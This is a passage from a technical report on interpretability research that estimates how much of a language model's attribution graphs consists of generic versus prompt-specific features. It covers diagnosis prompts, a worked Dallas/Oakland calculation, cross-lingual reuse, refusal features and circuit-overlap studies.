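*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, uses this graph to distinguish understanding from the repetition of medical text. The paper argues that if the model were merely repeating common associations, the graph's edges should run straight from the prompt's words to "visual disturbances". The suppression experiment is good evidence that the diagnosis affects the model's answer on this prompt. But the steps from symptoms to diagnosis and from diagnosis to further symptoms could each still be a learned association. The paper also compares the model's use of rival diagnoses to differential diagnosis, in which a doctor asks questions that help rule out alternatives.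 Another of the medical examples shows that this comparison needs more evidence.

### Adding up diagnoses or comparing them

Lindsey and colleagues describe graphs for three other patients.

| Patient | Suggested question | Main diagnoses in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 35, with an unusually severe headache that began at the gym | Neck stiffness | Subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) |
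| Woman, 24, with headache, fever, confusion and a stiff neck | Rash | Meningitis |
| Man, 45, with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles | Chest pain | Heart failure; acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) |

The first two cases broadly follow the preeclampsia pattern, although features for meningitis symptoms are also active for the 35-year-old woman, who is not especially likely to have meningitis. In the meningitis case, features for a stiff neck activate meningitis features, which promote "rash".

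The chest-pain case is harder to interpret. Features for swollen ankles and shortness of breath activate the heart-failure features, as expected. But the features for acute coronary syndrome receive only weak input from the listed symptoms, so it is unclear why they are active. The features for both diagnoses promote "chest", as do more general features for heart and circulation symptoms.

Asking about chest pain is an excellent way to tell the two conditions apart, because acute coronary syndrome more typically causes severe pain. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model chose the question for that reason, nor whether it was influenced by acute coronary syndrome being immediately life-threatening.

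The model may simply add up what each diagnosis predicts. As an invented example, suppose features for two illnesses are equally active, and each illness adds 2 to the score of every symptom it predicts. Both predict nausea but only one predicts blurred vision, so nausea scores 4 and blurred vision scores 2. The model then suggests asking about nausea, even though the answer wouldn't help distinguish the illnesses. A model that compared the diagnoses should prefer to ask about blurred vision.

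Researchers could test this by writing cases with two plausible diagnoses and checking whether the model scores shared symptoms higher. They could also suppress the features for the illness that doesn't predict blurred vision. The score of blurred vision should stay at 2 if the model only adds up the support from each diagnosis, but fall if the model compares them, because there would be no other diagnosis to rule out. The test should use scores rather than probabilities, since lowering the score of nausea would raise the probability of every other answer.

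The published chest-pain graph looks more like addition, because the diagnoses in it all support the same answer. However, a simplified diagram of one case could easily omit a comparison. Lindsey and colleagues think the model generally uses many heuristics in parallel in medical cases, some more clinically sound than others.

### Testing for a general diagnostic procedure

Four textbook cases are too few to establish that the model has a general procedure for diagnosis. A natural next experiment, similar to the swap of California for Texas, would be to replace the preeclampsia features with the meningitis features while leaving the pregnant patient's prompt unchanged. If the model then suggested asking about a rash, the later part of the circuit would have used the substituted diagnosis.

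As with the capitals, that result would not show whether the model has a general step that finds a useful question for any diagnosis, or a separate link from each illness to its best-known symptoms. To find out, researchers would need to look for features that promote symptoms whatever the illness, as the "say a capital" features promote capitals. The summary of the preeclampsia graph lists features for the patient's condition, the diagnoses and their symptoms, but none of this general kind.

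If these features exist, suppressing them should make the model name something other than a symptom, such as the illness itself or a treatment, while leaving the diagnosis features active. The effect would have to recur across many illnesses, including ones the researchers had not used to find the features. If the swaps worked but the researchers found no shared features, a collection of bespoke links with similar structure would be the better explanation.

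Work on other medical models offers only indirect evidence. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) studied a small model that predicts sequences of events in patients' health records. At the start of the network, 45.7% of its features responded to a single type of record entry. By layer 6, only 0.5% did, and a feature typically responded to about 30 types from several clinical categories. Medical features can therefore become broader in later layers, but breadth alone does not make them generic, and only 21% of the features reappeared when the researchers repeated the training from a different random starting point.

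## Calculating the generic share of one graph

Neither Ameisen and colleagues nor Lindsey and colleagues calculated the generic share of a graph for factual recall, addition, rhyme or diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues come closest when they remark that "a large fraction" of the active features and edges on a prompt are usually "boring", meaning they have a basic, obvious role.

To calculate a graph's generic share as a percentage, a researcher has to decide what to count, which version of the graph to use and which nodes to leave out.

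### Nodes, features, groups or influence

The simplest method is to count nodes, but a feature has a separate node for each position where it is active, so a feature active on ten tokens would count ten times. Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active on many neighbouring tokens, usually with similar edges each time. Counting each feature once avoids this repetition, but it gives a feature that barely affects the answer the same weight as one that determines it.

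Counting supernodes is less reliable because the total depends on who groups the features. Patel and colleagues found that groups made by a language model were as interpretable as those made by people, according to automated measures. Two equally interpretable versions of one graph could therefore have different generic shares.

The usual graph scores don't show which grouping is better. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025), an early version of the work on rule-based grouping, sorted the same features from a Michael Jordan graph in three ways. The completeness score was about 0.81 and the replacement score about 0.49 each time, because these scores depend on which features a researcher includes and not on how they are grouped. But the share of features that peaked on their group's usual token was 42.5% when they were grouped by how they responded to test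 prompts, 30.1% when grouped by layer, and 18.3% when grouped by similar activations.

Adding up influence gives important features more weight, but it favours long paths because it counts them once at every node. Suppose a signal about Texas passes through five bespoke features in a row, each with an influence of 0.1, while an equally strong signal about capitals passes through one generic feature. The Texas features have a total influence of 0.5 and the capital feature has 0.1, so the graph looks 83% bespoke even though the two signals contribute equally to the answer. Cross-layer transcoders reduce this distortion by collapsing many such chains, but they don't remove it.

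### Full, pruned or hand-drawn graphs

Pruning changes how many nodes there are to classify. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four influence thresholds.

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Moving from the smallest graph to the largest adds 209 nodes but only about 25% of the total influence, so the generic share is much more stable when measured by influence than by node count. As an invented example, suppose that every node is a feature and that 40% of the smallest graph is generic by either measure. The generic share of the largest graph would be lowest if all the added nodes were bespoke and highest if they were all generic. That range is 5% to 93% by count, but 29% to 56% by influence.

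Hand-drawn diagrams are the least suitable for this calculation. Three of the six groups in the Dallas diagram are generic, but the 50% share partly reflects which groups Lindsey and colleagues chose to draw. Ameisen and colleagues decided not to measure how much of the model's behaviour such diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts.

### "Boring" features and error nodes

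In attribution graphs for addition prompts, many features seem to represent only that the prompt is about mathematics or numbers, and many others make the model more likely to output some number. Lindsey and colleagues call these features essential to the model's function, but the features do not explain why the model answers 36+59 with 95 rather than 94.

Whether to include them depends on the purpose of the calculation. A measure of how much of the model's work is general should include them, since the model can't produce an answer without them. A measure of what makes the model produce one answer rather than another can leave them out, but the resulting share will usually be lower and is not comparable with a share that includes them.

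"Boring" also differs from "generic". A fourth "Dallas" feature that repeats what three others contribute is boring but bespoke, while the "_6 + _9" lookup feature is generic and central to the explanation of addition.

Ameisen and colleagues raise the possibility of isolating the interesting parts of a graph by ignoring any feature that is present on every prompt in a family of related prompts. This may make a diagram easier to read, but it is unsuitable for measuring the generic share, because recurrence across prompts is part of what makes a feature generic. For questions about state capitals, it would delete the features for "capital" and "say a capital" and keep those for Texas and Austin. The remaining graph would look almost entirely bespoke, even if the model relied heavily on general features.

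The deleted features are more useful for this purpose. Their share of the influence is an estimate of how much of the graph is generic within that family. The estimate depends on the choice of family. For example, if the family also included questions about sports, "say a capital" would no longer appear on every prompt.

Error nodes need a separate category because nobody can tell whether the activity they represent is generic or bespoke. If generic features have 30% of a graph's influence, bespoke features have 30% and errors have 40%, then the generic share is 50% of the part that features explain, but 30% of the total. Reporting only the 50% figure would imply that the unexplained part divides in the same way.

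### A worked example for Dallas

Giuseppe Birardi's LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* (November 2025) contains enough data to try the calculation on the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B. The graph is much smaller than the 1,182-feature version that Birardi and Paulo later studied. Birardi started with 322 nodes and kept the 80 most influential, which accounted for 59% of the total influence. These nodes represented 39 different features, which the software sorted into 13 groups.

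The next table shows the ten groups that Birardi lists by name. "Related" in a name means that the group's features respond diffusely to several connected words. The classification in the last column and the shares calculated from it are original to this report.

| Group | Features | Layers | Influence | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say (Austin) | 11 | 7–22 | 0.0354 | Bespoke |
| is | 7 | 0 | 0.0319 | Generic |
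| Texas | 5 | 0–20 | 0.0269 | Bespoke |
| (Texas) related | 2 | 1 | 0.0177 | Bespoke |
| Dallas | 3 | 1–22 | 0.0117 | Bespoke |
| Say (capital) | 4 | 12–20 | 0.0106 | Generic |
| (capital) related | 1 | 1 | 0.0096 | Generic |
| (containing) related | 1 | 1 | 0.0067 | Generic |
| capital | 1 | 0 | 0.0027 | Generic |
| of | 1 | 0 | 0.0027 | Generic |

The four bespoke groups have a combined influence of 0.0917, and the six generic groups have 0.0642. The generic share is therefore

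$$\frac{0.0642}{0.0642 + 0.0917} \approx 41\%.$$

Changing the rules changes the result considerably.

| Rule | By influence | By feature | By group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types as in the table above | 41% | 42% | 60% |
| Leaving out "is" and "of" | 24% | 25% | 50% |
| Counting "Say (Austin)" as generic | 64% | 72% | 70% |

Counting groups gives a higher figure than counting features in the top row because four of the six generic groups contain only one feature.

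Much of the variation comes from two groups. The "is" group accounts for half of the generic influence. Its features are in the first layer and peak on the word "is" in every test prompt. Birardi interprets them as strengthening whatever answer comes after "is", but the post includes no interventions to confirm this. If the features only detect a common word, a researcher studying how the model finds a capital could reasonably leave them out.

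"Say (Austin)" is the most influential group in the table. Counting it as generic would measure how common "say X" features are, not whether these particular features recur. The 41% figure is therefore the better starting point if the group's label is correct.

#### How uncertain the result is

The three groups that Birardi does not name make little difference. Each contains one feature and has an influence below 0.003, so including them would put the share between 39% and 44%.

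The rest of the graph matters far more. Birardi equates the 0.0354 for "Say (Austin)" with 9% of the circuit's influence, which implies a total of about 0.39. The ten groups add up to 0.156, or about 40% of that total. The generic share would be 16% if everything else in the graph were bespoke and 76% if it were all generic. Some of the remainder presumably comes from tokens and error nodes, which belong in neither category.

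The influence values may also be inaccurate. The graph file ranks nodes by influence and stores a running total for each, calculated before pruning. Subtracting the previous node's running total gives an estimate of a node's influence, but the estimate is too high if pruning removed nodes in between. For example, if three nodes have running totals of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.28, the third has an influence of 0.03, but if pruning removes the second, the subtraction gives 0.08. Birardi warns that this method provides only a proxy.

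The same problem affects another comparison in the post. Birardi divides the graph into 8 "generalists" and 75 "specialists" and reports nearly equal average influence for the two groups, 0.538 and 0.540. These averages can't be in the same units as the table, where 11 features together have an influence of 0.0354. They are probably averages of the running totals, so they are not evidence that generalists and specialists matter equally.

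The numbers 8 and 75 don't give a generic share of about 10% either. Birardi defines generalists in one place as features active at five or more token positions, and in another as features active on five or more test prompts. Both definitions measure only breadth. The two groups also add up to 83, more than twice the number of features.

### Comparing Dallas with Oakland

Classifying features by their labels is only a substitute for checking whether they recur. Birardi made a small check of this kind by repeating the analysis with Oakland. The results include several percentages that appear to conflict:

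- 25 features appear in both graphs, which Birardi describes as 12.8% of the Dallas features.
- Elsewhere in the post, 25 of 39 Dallas features, or 64.1%, transfer to Oakland.
- Seven of the 23 groups found across the two graphs, or 30%, appear in both.

#### Why 12.8% and 64% describe the same result

The first two figures almost certainly describe the same 25 features with different denominators. If 25 features are 12.8% of the total, the total is 195, or 39 features times the five test prompts Birardi used. The calculation seems to have counted each Dallas feature once per test prompt but each shared feature only once.

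Other numbers in the comparison support this explanation. Birardi lists 55 "Say (Austin)" features and 35 "is" features there, exactly five times the 11 and 7 in the table of groups. The influence values in the accompanying chart are also about five times as large. The correct figure for the overlap is therefore 64%, which is the only one given in Birardi's preprint of the same work. The 64% in the table of counting rules is unrelated.

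The correction also removes the evidence for Birardi's conclusion that most features encode particular facts, which the post gives as the reason for the "low" overlap of 12.8%. The corrected overlap is 64%, so most of the selected features in the Dallas graph also appear in the Oakland graph.

#### Why fewer groups than features recur

The 30% figure for groups is correct but uses a different kind of denominator. The 23 groups include those found only in the Oakland graph, such as "California", which could never have counted as shared. The seven shared groups are 54% of the 13 groups in the Dallas graph. The preprint's chart shows "Say (capital)" with nearly the same influence in both graphs, but Birardi does not include it among the seven. Adding it would raise the share to 62%, close to the figure for features.

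Group names also hide some of the overlap. The software names groups after words in the test prompts, so the same feature can be in "(Texas) related" for Dallas and "(California) related" for Oakland. Only 17 of the 25 shared features (68%) stayed in a group with the same name. Birardi reports that no group specific to Texas appeared in the Oakland graph, but this is partly because of how the software names groups.

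#### Where in the model the overlap occurs

The overlap is greatest in the early layers. The table gives the shared features in each range of layers as a percentage of the smaller graph's features.

| Layers | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | 80–92% |
| 7–12 | 67–100% |
| 16–22 | 0–50% |

On average, the shared features are in layer 6.3 and the others in layer 16.4, out of 26 layers. The figures for individual layers are less reliable because most layers have only a few of the 39 features.

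Birardi concludes that the early layers form a general "backbone" and the late layers specialise in particular answers. The late layers plausibly do specialise, since the two prompts need different answers. The evidence for the backbone is weaker because the prompts differ only in the name of the city. Early features often respond to particular words, so two nearly identical sentences should activate many of the same features even if the model has no general method for finding capitals.

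Lindsey and colleagues compared translated paragraphs, in which the words did differ, and found that features in the early layers were mostly specific to one language. A better test of the backbone would use prompts that refer to the same capital in different words, such as "the seat of government of the state where Dallas is located". Birardi lists paraphrases among the variations that the study did not test.

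#### What the 64% does to the worked example

The 64% overlap counts features without weighting them by influence and comes from one pair of prompts about US state capitals, so it is not itself a generic share of 64%. Birardi also compares the result with an expected overlap of 50% (p = 0.054), but there is no particular reason to expect half the features to recur by chance.

The shared features' similar activations may also be less informative than they look. Birardi reports that 72% of these features had identical activations in the two cases. Two of the five test prompts for Dallas name no city or state. If the Oakland test used the same two, any feature that responded most strongly to one of them would have the same activation in both cases.

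Even so, the comparison suggests that the 41% calculated from labels may be too low for this family of prompts. Of the 39 Dallas features, 21 are in the four groups classified as bespoke, which are named after Texas, Dallas or Austin. Only 18 are outside those groups, including the three in unnamed groups, so at least seven of the 25 shared features must come from the bespoke groups.

The "(Texas) related" group is the clearest candidate for reclassification. One of its two features responds most strongly to "Texas" (101 on Birardi's scale), but almost as strongly to "Dallas" and "state" (both 91) and considerably to "capital" (75). Birardi also uses the change from "(Texas) related" to "(California) related" as an example of a shared feature changing groups. If both features in the group respond to US states in general, the generic share rises from 41% to 53%.

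Some of the "Say (Austin)" features may also be more general than their name suggests. According to the preprint, when the city changed, nearly all the shared features peaked in the position appropriate to the new capital. Birardi and Paulo later found that 15 "Say (Austin)" features reappeared as "Say (Sacramento)", which also suggests that they are more general. Such features might promote capitals in general or only detect that an answer is about to follow.

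A more accurate calculation would add up the influence of the 25 shared features without relying on the names of their groups. Birardi's table gives influence only by group, so this would require the feature-level data in the project's public code repository. Repeating the comparison with more cities, reworded questions and other subjects would show how much of that influence comes from features that are useful beyond questions about US state capitals.

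## How much is reused across prompts, languages and tasks

The Dallas and Oakland graphs, which overlap by 64%, come from two sentences that differ by one word. Other researchers have compared prompts that differ in language, subject or task, and their estimates of reuse range from about 4% to nearly 100%. Much of this variation arises because some count active features, some count influential features, and others count larger parts of the model, such as attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

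### One question in three languages

When the Anthropic team asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 multilingual features were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

A feature's activity depends only on its input, but its influence also depends on everything between it and the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the path from feature to answer differs between languages. The multilingual "say large" features connect directly to English words more strongly than to words in other languages. In French and Chinese, more of their effect passes through features that promote a word in one language. Those features also receive input from elsewhere, so the multilingual features have a smaller share of the influence on the answer.

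A feature's influence can change even when its own effect does not. Suppose a feature adds 6 to the score of the answer on two prompts. If the inputs to the answer total 20 on the first prompt and 60 on the second, the feature's share is 30% on the first and 10% on the second. Pruning might then keep it in the first graph and remove it from the second. The 37% figure (10 of 27) can therefore leave out features that are reused, while the 74% figure (20 of 27) can include features that are active but do little.

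Interventions are better evidence, and the team ran three kinds:

- They replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced the features for small size with features for heat, also from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the early features that detect the prompt's language, and the answer changed language.

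The synonym features needed six times their normal activation, but the swap began to work at about four times in all three languages. Features found in English therefore seem to work about equally well in the French and Chinese circuits.

A feature can be multilingual without being generic. The heat features are useful in any language, but only when the subject is heat, whereas the antonym features could help with many adjectives.

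### Overlap between translations

To measure sharing on ordinary text, the Anthropic team compared paragraphs with their French and Chinese translations. For each pair of translations and each layer, they divided the number of features active in both texts by the number active in either. They did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, because some features are active on almost any text.

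The overlap peaked in the middle layers. It was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in the 18-layer model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script. The larger model may have more general concepts, although the two models have different dictionaries. The test counted a feature as active if it responded anywhere in a paragraph, so it measures shared activity rather than shared influence.

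Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, repeated this kind of analysis with models and transcoders that they released publicly. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. For each feature $f$, they calculated the proportion $p_l$ of its active passages that were in language $l$, and then the entropy

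$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l,$$

rescaled so that the maximum is 1. A feature that is active equally often in all five languages scores 1, and a feature active in only one language scores 0. A feature split evenly between two languages scores about 0.43.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The pattern was similar for every mixture of languages and also appeared in Llama 3.2 1B. It was absent from the 4-layer models, which may be too shallow for it. A 12-layer model trained without English had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so sharing in the middle layers does not depend on English.

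The overlap between English features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training text increased. The other languages' features overlapped more with one another, at 89%.

The score measures reuse across languages but not across subjects, so a feature for rabbits in all five languages would score 1 despite being bespoke. Conversely, Harrasse and colleagues found a few late features that were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. A feature like this for French scores close to 0, even though it recurs on French prompts about almost anything. When the researchers replaced one language's late features with another's, the right word in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking, but usually reached first place only after further changes.

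Some of the language-specific activity in early layers comes from how the models divide text into tokens. Tokenization often splits Arabic words into small fragments, which layers as late as the third have to reassemble. The models the researchers trained are also very small by current standards, with at most 178 million parameters.

### Features shared by 200 harmful requests

Refusals are an example of feature reuse across subjects within one language. The Anthropic team built attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from the Sorry Bench dataset and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen were consistently influential on the prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. This test measures influence as well as recurrence, so it is stronger than a test of shared activity. It shows only that the features are generic among harmful requests, because the set contained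 no other kind.

The graph for a direct question about making a bomb illustrates how narrow features lead to these general ones:

1. Features for "bomb" and the word "make" activate features for making a bomb.
2. Those activate features for requests about dangerous weapons.
3. Together with features for dialogue, the weapons features activate general features for harmful requests and refusals.
4. The general features promote "I", the usual first word of a refusal.

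In the Dallas graph, a generic path and a bespoke path run side by side and meet near the output. Here, by contrast, the bespoke features come first and feed into the generic ones, so many different subjects can lead to the same response.

The team found the same arrangement beyond single prompts. Features for particular dangers, such as hidden "backdoors" in software, respond mostly to ordinary text. They feed into features that respond to many kinds of harmful request, usually in a conversation with an assistant. Dictionaries trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features.

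The researchers suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from many sources. Fine-tuning, the later training that makes it an assistant, would then connect them to a general feature for harmful requests.

The missing refusal features are weak evidence for this history, because a dictionary trained without conversations may lack such features even if the model has them. A more direct test would be to train a dictionary on the same conversations before and after fine-tuning, and check whether the general features appear only afterwards.

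Refusal also does not seem to depend on one all-purpose feature. The output vectors of the refusal features form several loose clusters, so the mechanism is probably more complicated than a single scale from harmless to harmful.

### Connections that hold across prompts

To find the features that feed into a general harmful-request feature, the team used global weights, which estimate how strongly two features are connected across all prompts. The starting point is the virtual weight between a source $s$ and a target $t$:

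$$V_{st} = \left(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} W_{enc,t}.$$

This is the weight of an edge in an attribution graph without the matrix $J$, which carried the effect of one prompt's attention patterns.

Virtual weights are subject to interference because millions of features share the residual stream. Almost any two features have a nonzero weight between them by accident, including pairs that are never active together. In the 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

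One remedy is to study only the features active on a narrow set of prompts, as Ameisen and colleagues did for addition. Another is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. The team tried two versions. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is

$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{st},$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and the target, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens, and $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations often have unrelated causes, so the preferred version gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

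$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

Suppose a target has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 3 on four tokens. Source A has a virtual weight of 10 but is active only on the first token, where the target is inactive, so its ERA and TWERA are both zero. Source B has a virtual weight of 2 and activations of 0, 2, 2 and 4. Its ERA is (2 + 4)/4 × 2, or 3. Its TWERA is (1 × 2 + 3 × 4)/(1 + 3) × 2, or 7. The correction removes A's connection even though A's virtual weight is five times B's.

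For the "say a game name" feature, TWERA removed many of the unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for the sport of ultimate frisbee. But it can give a high score to a pair with a tiny virtual weight if the two features are often active together. It handles inhibition badly, because a source feature that succeeds in switching off its target is never active at the same time as the target. Both measures also omit effects that pass through attention heads.

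A connection can have a high TWERA without being generic. If the four tokens in the example were part of a set of 4,000, with both features inactive on all the others, B's ERA would fall from 3 to 0.003 but its TWERA would still be 7. A connection from "Texas" to "say Austin" could therefore score as highly as one between two features that the model uses constantly. Global weights help researchers find which features a given feature usually connects to, but to tell whether a connection is generic, researchers also need to count how often the model uses it.

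### From attention heads to neurons

Researchers measured reuse before attribution graphs existed, usually by comparing attention heads. Merullo and colleagues found that the name and colour tasks shared 25 of 32 important heads. Four of the others were important only for names and three only for colours. Most of the shared heads detect a repeated word or copy a word from the prompt into the answer.

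Although most of the circuit is shared, the colour task also depends on three heads used only for colours. These heads collect information about which object the question concerns. When the researchers blocked their attention to the question, accuracy fell from about 50% to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three colours. Doing the same to three randomly chosen heads had no noticeable effect.

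Two tasks may also share heads because their answers have the same format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tested whether heads selected on symbolic problems also affect answers to problems written in ordinary language, and found partial reuse. Both kinds of problem required a "yes" or "no", so the heads might help weigh the evidence or only help produce that kind of answer. After reviewing earlier work, the paper advises against assuming that heads will or won't be reused in a new setting.

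Li and Subramani made the broadest comparison, using six tasks and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers kept the 10% of units that mattered most. A task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of its examples. They then measured reuse as

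$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|},$$

where $S$ is the task's circuit, $C_i$ is the set of units for example $i$, and $n$ is the number of examples. It is the average portion of an example's circuit that belongs to the common one.

Two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, ranked the units. Both estimate how the answer would change if a unit's activity were replaced with its activity on an altered prompt that has a different answer. Median reuse was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% and 4.5% when they were neurons.

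The few neurons that recurred were important. With circuits found by EAP-IG, removing a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Li and Subramani call this difference the specificity gap. It was only 0.7 points for circuits made of heads and blocks.

The tests on Gemma 2 2B also included features from sparse autoencoders. The next table gives the results with EAP-IG, with the specificity gap as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy.

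| Unit | Number in the model | Reuse within a task | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 234 | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Learned features | 425,984 | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Features were reused more than neurons on average, mostly because of addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. That fits the earlier finding that many sums share the same lookup features. For logic and science questions, feature reuse was 2% to 5%.

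In the name task, the model still answered every question correctly when the researchers removed the 256 features that recurred across examples. But when they removed the most important features for each example separately, the correct name became far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features in the circuit represent the template of the sentence, while the features that select the name vary from one example to the next.

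These figures probably underestimate how much of the whole computation is general. Both ranking methods multiply by the difference in a unit's activity between the original and altered prompts, so a feature that is equally active on two sums, such as one that indicates only that the text is about arithmetic, scores zero. This leaves out many of the "boring" features that would raise a graph's generic share. The features also come from autoencoders, not the cross-layer transcoders used for most attribution graphs, so the 17.3% may not hold for those graphs.

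### Why large units overlap

An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons. Two tasks could use all the same blocks but different neurons within each one, so high block overlap does not show that the tasks share any computation inside those blocks.

The small number of MLP blocks also forces circuits to overlap. Gemma 2 2B has only 26, and a circuit with 10% of the model's components contains 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks when EAP-IG is used. If two unrelated tasks each have a circuit of 23 blocks, the circuits must share at least 20, so their overlap is at least 20/26, or 77%. The measured averages for the two Gemma models were 83% and 88%, not far above that minimum. For the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits contain more attention heads, the averages were between 45% and 49%.

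The choice of ranking method also changed the list of components, and by more than the choice of task did. Across the five models, the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Percentages from different studies are hard to compare unless the studies used the same method and the same kind of unit.

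Small units can cause the opposite error, because counting identical units misses cases where different neurons or features do the same job on different examples. Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several, can have the same effect. Low reuse of small units therefore doesn't prove that the model solves each example differently.

### Variants of the same task

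Testing whether a circuit works on another version of its task avoids some of these problems. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, difficulty or subject but not the rule for finding the answer. They identified one circuit per variant in each of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, except for tasks that the model performed badly. Each circuit was the most important 5% of the connections between components.

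They measured each circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's preference for the right answer the circuit reproduces when the rest of the model receives activity from an altered prompt. A score of 1 means a full match, and 0 means the circuit does no better than having no circuit. They counted a circuit as transferring to another variant if it did about as well there as that variant's own circuit. The next table gives the results for 136 pairs.

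| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding an object in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. Transfer in only one direction can mean that one variant needs everything the other needs, plus something extra. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the circuit for sums of two did not work for sums of three.

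In the box task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of them. In Qwen2.5 7B, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list shared 60% to 76% of their connections, while those for the first and eighth positions shared 41%. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. So questions that look like the same task to a person can require substantially different parts of the model.

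Overlap in connections was a poor guide to whether a circuit would transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither.

Rai and colleagues also found that combining examples can make narrow mechanisms look general. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but only 28% of its connections were in both original circuits. Another 15% were only in the addition circuit, and 55% were only in the box circuit. A circuit that works on varied prompts may therefore be several circuits joined together, so researchers need to check what each part does on each kind of prompt before calling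 it generic.

### A recurring core in concept graphs

The studies of tasks mostly used components and neurons. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) instead measured recurrence in attribution graphs built from cross-layer transcoders. These graphs explain the score of a probe rather than the next token. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from the model's internal activity. The paper studied probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, and its main results are for Gemma 2 2B.

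For each concept, Palit and colleagues identified the features that best predicted the probe's score, then checked how often those features appeared in the graphs of 100 prompts. These features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a randomly chosen feature. Most of the other features varied from prompt to prompt. Palit and colleagues conclude that each concept has a stable core of features, and that the features around it change with the prompt.

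The comparison is a weak test, however. A feature that appears on only one or two prompts can't do much to predict the score across 100, so the selection method favours features that recur. Most features in a large dictionary are also inactive on any given prompt, so a random feature is easy to beat. The researchers recorded only whether a feature was present, so the ratio doesn't measure how much of a graph's influence belongs to the core.

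Graphs that ended at adjacent layers also overlapped by about 90% from the middle of the model onwards. Some of this overlap is expected, because two such graphs can include most of the same earlier features.

Recurring features may reflect the choice of prompts more than the concept being studied. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of the 100 graphs but was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect the kind of text rather than sentiment. Another feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts but in no graphs of simple recall prompts. It responds to comparisons between two options, such as "formal or casual", which were common in the reasoning questions. Testing the same concepts on texts from other sources would show which features depend on the dataset rather than the concept.

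How much is reused also depends on which output the graph explains. Removing features found only in the toxicity probe's graphs lowered the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing features found only in the next-token graphs changed the token every time but barely moved the score. A feature can therefore recur in almost every graph for one output and be missing from the graphs for another, even on the same prompts.

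## How the choice of dictionary changes the classification

Researchers count how often a feature recurs within a fixed dictionary, whose features depend on the size and type they chose and on the random values at the start of training. Another dictionary for the same model might divide the same computation into broader or narrower features. A feature's breadth and the share of a graph that is generic would then depend partly on the dictionary.

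### Splitting and absorption

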